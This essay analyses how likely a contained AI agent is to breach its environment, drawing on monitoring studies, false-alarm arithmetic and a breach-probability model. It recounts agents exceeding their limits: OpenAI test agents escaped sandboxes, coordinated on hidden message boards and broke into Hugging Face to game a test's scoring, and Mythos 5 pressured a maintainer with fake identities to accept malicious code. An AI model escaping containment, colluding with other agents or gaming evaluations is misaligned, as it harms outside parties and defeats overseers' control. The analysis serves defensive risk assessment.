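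*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to watching an agent work than tests of judging answers do. In its experiments, GPT-5.4-mini oversaw the stronger GPT-5.4 on software tasks. The researchers set a maximum rate of misaligned behaviour and measured the actual rate. With one overseer, a 5% target produced a 7.1% rate and a 20% target produced 21.4%. Adding a second overseer lowered these to 6.4% and 20.7%. A weak monitor can therefore be useful, but every measured rate was above its target, and a 7.1% failure rate would be far too high if each failure were a breach.

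A larger monitor helps up to a point. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), monitors of three sizes checked other models' reasoning on maths problems for cheating. Larger monitors did better, although the largest was not much better than one a fifth of its size, and stronger cheaters were harder to catch.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that capability was not the main problem. Nine models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether a reply contained another customer's data. On the easiest cases, a 20-line program scored 100% and the models averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, though a test of nine models could only detect a strong relationship. Telling the models exactly what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A company with a weak monitor may therefore gain more from writing specific checks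 than from paying for a better model.

### How often security teams notice intruders

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two red team tests it ran at the same time with nearly identical methods. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that both organisations lost control of their whole domain. One, a government services organisation, learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), its tools had raised alerts, but the attack largely continued.

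The other organisation, which WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) identifies as a water utility, did much better than the headline suggests. Its staff spotted and isolated the first intrusion. According to Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026), the red team then switched to a test that assumed the team was already inside, and the staff caught some of that activity too. The utility would have won if the first detection had ended the attack for good, as it could for an AI agent.

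If we include the two earlier tests, one of four organisations stopped the first intrusion promptly. The 95% interval for that rate is 1% to 81%, and CISA presumably publishes the most instructive tests, so we can't estimate a catch rate from these four cases.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of work on real intrusions by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. In 2025, victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. The IT workers are probably the closest human equivalent of a contained agent, since they are insiders with legitimate access.

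The 52% is not a catch rate either, because it excludes intrusions that nobody found and those that staff stopped early enough not to need an investigator. It also doesn't indicate whether the intruder had already taken the data.

The detection delays are more informative. If the chance of detection were constant over time, a median delay of 14 days would mean a 1.6% chance of noticing an intruder within eight hours, and a median of 122 days would mean a 0.2% chance. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to compromise the Zero Energy network, so staff with the 14-day median would have about a 3% chance of noticing in time. An AI monitor can read logs continuously and should be much faster, but only if its alarms don't wait in a queue for the same staff.

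### Defenders facing unfamiliar attackers

A company can test its monitor before relying on it, but the result may apply only to the attacker used in the test. Studies of automated defenders on simulated networks show how much results can vary between attackers. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers against expert defenders on three networks, including CAGE-4, a standard test for such defenders. An attack counted as successful if it disrupted at least one machine.

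| Attacker | CAGE-4 | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers trained by trial and error (best result) | 78.5% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Foundation-Sec, a language model for security | 18.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss, a pair of general language models | 2.0% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
| DeepHat, a language model for security | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against the same CAGE-4 defender, the success rate ranged from 0% to 78.5%. The attackers' ranking also reversed on the largest network, so predictions from a single rating per attacker would have been badly wrong. Part of the trained attackers' advantage came from practicing against that same defender. An agent that can practice against a copy of its monitor could gain the same advantage, which is a good reason to deny it access to the monitor.

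The breach rate also depends on how a breach is defined. Every attacker in the table got into at least one machine in every run, so counting that as a breach would give every attacker a rate of 100%. On CAGE-4, the best attacker set off an average of 0.10 detections per run, so the defender detected it in at most one run in ten.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined the two main published defenders for this test. Against the standard attacker, the defenders lost an average of 187 and 136 points per run. Against an attacker that concentrated on causing damage, they lost 1,116 and 843, about six times as much. The same defender did better both times, so the first test ranked them correctly but greatly understated the losses. Because of luck, two identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points on the same set of runs, while only 4.65 points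 separated first and second place on the public leaderboard.

In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a different simulator. Their defenders had trained against attackers that followed simple search rules, and all did much worse against one that had learned by practice. All of these attackers are far simpler than a current AI agent. A catch rate measured with last year's agent, or with staff imitating an agent, could be just as misleading.

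### The false alarm problem

If one action in 100,000 is part of an attack and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every attack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point with a million harmless actions, which would produce 10,000 false alarms. The table assumes the monitor spots 90% of attacks and a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

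| False alarm rate | False alarms per attack | Time to check them | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 hours | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50 minutes | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 5 minutes | 47% |

Stopping the agent automatically at every alarm avoids the queue but makes the agent much less useful. With a 1% false alarm rate, 63% of harmless runs of 100 actions would end early. Sending every alarm to a person may make the company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and starts approving actions without looking. In the model, sending the reviewer more alarms beyond a certain point lets more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has measured where that point lies for real reviewers.

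Broader checks catch more leaks but wrongly flag more clean traffic. In Xu's experiments, a narrow check flagged 0.9% of clean traffic and caught 1.4% of the leaks outside the field it examined. A broad check flagged 75.7% of clean traffic and caught 90.4% of those leaks.

Automated defenders also perform badly when there are false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues tested a simple defender that acted on every alert. With perfect alerts, it avoided 92% of the losses that an undefended network would have suffered. In a second test, each observable attack step had a 1% chance per turn of raising a false alert, and each real attack step had a 1% chance of raising no alert. The networks had about 260 observable steps on average, so this rate produced about three false alerts per turn. The defender then avoided only 24% of the losses, partly because its own shutdowns counted as losses. The network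 of virtual machines behind the simulation had a false alert rate of 3.3% per attack step when simulated staff were using it.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared automated defenders with five human operators during two-hour attacks on a network of 37 machines. The people handled false alarms better and had the lowest total cost. A simple automated defender blocked the attacker but made many machines unusable.

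A second check can reduce the number of alarms that reach people. Suppose a cheap monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless actions. A better monitor then checks only the flagged actions and passes on 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless actions among them. If the monitors' mistakes are independent and there are 100,000 harmless actions per attack, people see 10 false alarms per attack instead of 1,000, but the share of attacks caught falls from 90% to 81%.

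Very low alarm rates are possible in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own tests, and none reached the highest severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

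### What favours each side

A company watching its own agent has some advantages that ordinary security teams lack, and so does the agent.

| Favours the company | Favours the agent |
|---|---|
| It owns the environment and can test the agent on a copy. | It starts inside the network. |
| It can log every action. | Its accounts are legitimate, so hostile actions can look like ordinary work. |
| It can limit what the agent may reach. | It can act faster than people can respond. |
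| It can end a run at any moment. | It may run as many copies. |

The company's advantages help only if it uses them. Mandiant attributes much of the recent rise in how long intruders go undetected to intrusions on devices that lack standard monitoring, and an agent that can reach such a device can work there unseen. The ability to end a run also doesn't help while the person who must approve it is asleep. Human attackers already leave little time to wait for approval. According to Kutscher, a criminal group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to another group in 2022, but the median was 22 seconds in 2025.

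### A full estimate

Combining all these steps gives an estimate of how likely a breach is at the payroll company within a year if the agent tries. As before, a breach means the agent reads at least one salary record. The calculation has three parts.

1. A successful route gets past the monitor unless the monitor spots the attack and the response arrives in time. The chance of getting past is *e* = 1 − (chance of spotting × chance of stopping in time).
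2. If each attempt would succeed with probability *u* when nobody is watching, a copy of the agent that can make *n* attempts causes a breach with probability *w* = *e* × [1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*]. As in the earlier example, attempts that would have failed anyway count as neither breaches nor catches.
3. If the network has a usable route with probability *v*, and there are *r* copies or restarts, the chance of a breach is *v* × [1 − (1 − *w*)^*r*].

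The inputs below are illustrative. The last column gives the result when one input moves from its low-risk to its high-risk value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low risk | Middle | High risk | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network has a route this agent can use (*v*) | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2.3% to 23% |
| Attempt succeeds on such a network, monitor off (*u*) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 6.5% to 9.4% |
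| Monitor spots the attack | 99% | 90% | 60% | 5.8% to 17% |
| Response arrives in time | 99% | 90% | 50% | 5.8% to 18% |
| Attempts per copy (*n*) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 5.2% to 9.4% |
| Copies and restarts (*r*) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.8% to 18% |

The chance of a breach is 9.4% with all six inputs at their middle values, 0.01% with all at their low-risk values, and 50% with all at their high-risk values. The extremes are unlikely, since all six middle values would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the range is so wide that the 9.4% figure would be misleading on its own.

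As in the estimate from CyberArena's capture rates, the most important single input is whether the network has a route the agent can use. Spotting and stopping matter more than the route if they change together, as they might when the company replaces its monitor or when overworked staff stop reading alerts. Moving both from low risk to high risk raises the chance of a breach from 1.2% to 19%. These comparisons depend on the ranges, so a company that has tested its network thoroughly would have a narrower range in the first row and should worry more about the monitor.

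The agent's skill matters mainly in the first row, because a better agent can use routes that a weaker one can't. Its success rate per attempt seems to matter least, because an agent that can use a route at all will usually find it within ten attempts. If the next model could certainly get through this network, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, the first input would become 100% and the middle estimate would rise from 9.4% to 47%. A better agent might also be harder to spot, which would raise the estimate further.

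Staff also need enough time to check the alarms the monitor raises. If the agent takes a million actions a year and staff can check ten alarms on each of 250 working days, the monitor can flag at most 0.25% of actions. If it has to flag 1% of actions to spot 90% of attacks, three in four alarms would go unchecked, and the real catch rate would be much lower than the one assumed in the table.

Two of the inputs are easy to improve. If the company stops every copy at the first catch and restarts none until it has found the cause, the middle estimate falls from 9.4% to about 3.8%. If the monitor can also pause the agent without waiting for approval, so that 99% of responses arrive in time, the estimate falls further to 2.2%.

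## Checking the estimate against real incidents

Nobody has enough records of AI agents breaking out to check a figure like the payroll company's 9.4%. But well-documented incidents can help check the assumptions behind it, such as how often staff who spot an attack stop it in time, and whether copies of an agent act independently. Two such incidents happened in July 2026, both during tests of hacking skill.

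### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test in which each agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting one particular software flaw. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

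Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and had no permitted way to contact the other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and this service was the weakest part of the containment. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report.

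| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for others during training | – |
| Late May | Some reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | They took control of the package service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Their activity crashed the service | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
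| 8 July | They set up a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed and cut them off |
| 19–20 July | They took control of a group of OpenAI research servers | An alert went off, and OpenAI stopped the test |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, so this was a breach. But most of the agents were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate, and by that standard the attack failed, because they found nothing that helped. According to OpenAI, many already had an answer that would have passed, because the scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

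### Noticing an attack and stopping it

Hugging Face noticed the break-in six days before OpenAI's own alert. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was found when an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they first read its internal files, much faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations. That was still too slow, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to administrator control over several groups of servers.

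Hugging Face was also only partly responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, had stopped running by early 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, so the main failure was in the response. In the payroll estimate, the response had a 90% chance of arriving in time. If staff spotted every attack but never stopped one in time, the middle estimate would rise from 9.4% to 20%, which is the chance that the network has a route the agent can use. One incident can't show how common such failures are, since an attack that staff stop quickly rarely makes the news. But a company could easily have an excellent monitor and still have a breach risk close to 20%. To find out,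 it needs to test more than the monitor, by sending its staff a realistic alert and timing their response.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test. OpenAI would also have had to respond to the alert better than it did on 27 June. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

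### When agents share what they learn

The formula for many copies treats each copy as working alone, but the agents at Hugging Face worked together. One asked the others to look for login details, a second found some, and a third was the first to run commands on the servers.

Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of the 700 does is about 0.07%. If the agents share every discovery, the group needs only one agent to make each, and its chance of success is 99.7%. With ten agents, sharing raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.09%.

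These numbers are invented, and real sharing is less efficient. The agents at Hugging Face sometimes interfered with each other. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped, but they think the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, however long it ran. A company whose agents can communicate should therefore treat them as one attacker with a very large budget.

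Stopping some of the agents did not stop the rest. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt the package service, and the agents had a new one two days later. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use, and thinks this training reinforced the habit of communicating this way. On 19 July, agents running on yet another model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The payroll estimate treats each restart as a fresh attempt at the same odds, which is too optimistic if anything from the last attempt remains in the model or the network.

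### The Mythos 5 test

The second case occurred during a hacking challenge that AISI ran on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The tenth was one of 35 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

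AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent escaped from its sandbox. If a breach means acting against outsiders, Mythos 5 had a breach rate of 21% (95% interval 10% to 36%). If a breach means getting the malicious code accepted, the most serious attempt failed, but a single failure is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

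The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, although it came up to three days after the first action. Stopping every run mattered because later agents had found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The reuse also means the runs were not independent, so the true interval around the 21% should be wider.

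AISI and Anthropic both published follow-up investigations in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

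According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it attacks in real use. Tests may also overestimate attacks if a model attacks because no real person seems likely to be harmed, though the replays give little reason to rely on that.

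### Trying and succeeding

Every entrant in a hacking contest is trying to win, so the results can only measure how often attempts succeed. The chance of a breach in a year is the chance that the agent tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The payroll company's 9.4% is the chance of success if the agent tries. If the agent had a 10% chance of trying during the year, the chance of a breach would be 0.94%.

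The incidents suggest that an agent is much more likely to try to break containment when its assigned task is impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In AISI's test, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Letting an agent report a task as impossible, without penalty, is an easy way to remove one reason for trying to break out.

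Agents can also draw each other into an attack. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", about 3.5% of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Suppose each of ten copies has a 10% chance of attempting an attack on its own. All ten will almost never try together if they decide independently, but there is a 65% chance that they all will if the first to try persuades the rest.

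Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that told a person what was happening. Only three to six considered telling someone, and some of those saw no easy way to do it. A company should give its agents a way to report each other, but it should not count on them using it.

Both incidents happened with some safeguards switched off so that testers could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI has since found that its normal product settings can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. But even a small chance per run adds up over many runs. Dividing Mythos 5's 21% by 100 gives 0.21%. If every run carried that risk independently, an agent with 1,000 runs a year would have an 88% chance of trying such an attack at least once. To keep the yearly chance below 10%, it would have to try in fewer than about one run in 9,500.

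Multiplying the chance that an agent tries to break out by the chance that it succeeds also assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose half of a company's agents are persistent, with a 20% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding if they do, while the other half never try and could not succeed. The averages are 10% and 10%, which gives a breach rate of 1%, but the true rate is 2%. OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board, and extra time usually helps an attack succeed too, so the estimate may be too low.

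### How many runs had no incident

Calculating how often agents try requires a count of the runs in which nothing happened, which is hard to get. The nearest thing to it is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents, then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and nothing else as serious.

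The first search gives a rate of one incident in 47,000 transcripts, and the last gives one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the last search included many transcripts of work unrelated to hacking. An agent that had no way to reach an outside system couldn't have attacked one, so including such runs makes the rate look too low. The rate should be calculated only from runs in which the agent had an opportunity to attack. Even the first search's rate may be of little use to the payroll company, because all four incidents came from tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

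Wijk and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their roughly 1,300 transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the message board. They could study how agents joined the attack but not why most agents never found the board. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information, although they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had falsified, mostly as small, obvious tests.

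Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on who notices it. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, the public might have learned of it much later or not at all. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour that it might have missed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. Those logs would be far more useful if they also recorded the number of runs in which an agent could have attacked but did not.

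### Two reasons a risk can be low

Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed that argument in October 2026 and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But METR doubted that Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment.

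Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on ruling out misalignment, because a misaligned model that can't do much damage still poses a low risk. METR's best guess was the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for counterevidence and published the incident that its first search had missed.

The reason a breach is unlikely still matters, because a risk that is low for lack of ability can rise quickly. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of trying and a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and another has a 0.1% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding. Both have a 0.05% chance of causing a breach. If the next model succeeds every time it tries, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, the first agent's risk rises to 50% and the second's only to 0.1%. A company could use contest results to help anticipate such a rise in ability, but not to tell which of the two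 agents it has. AISI (2026) takes the cautious view that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
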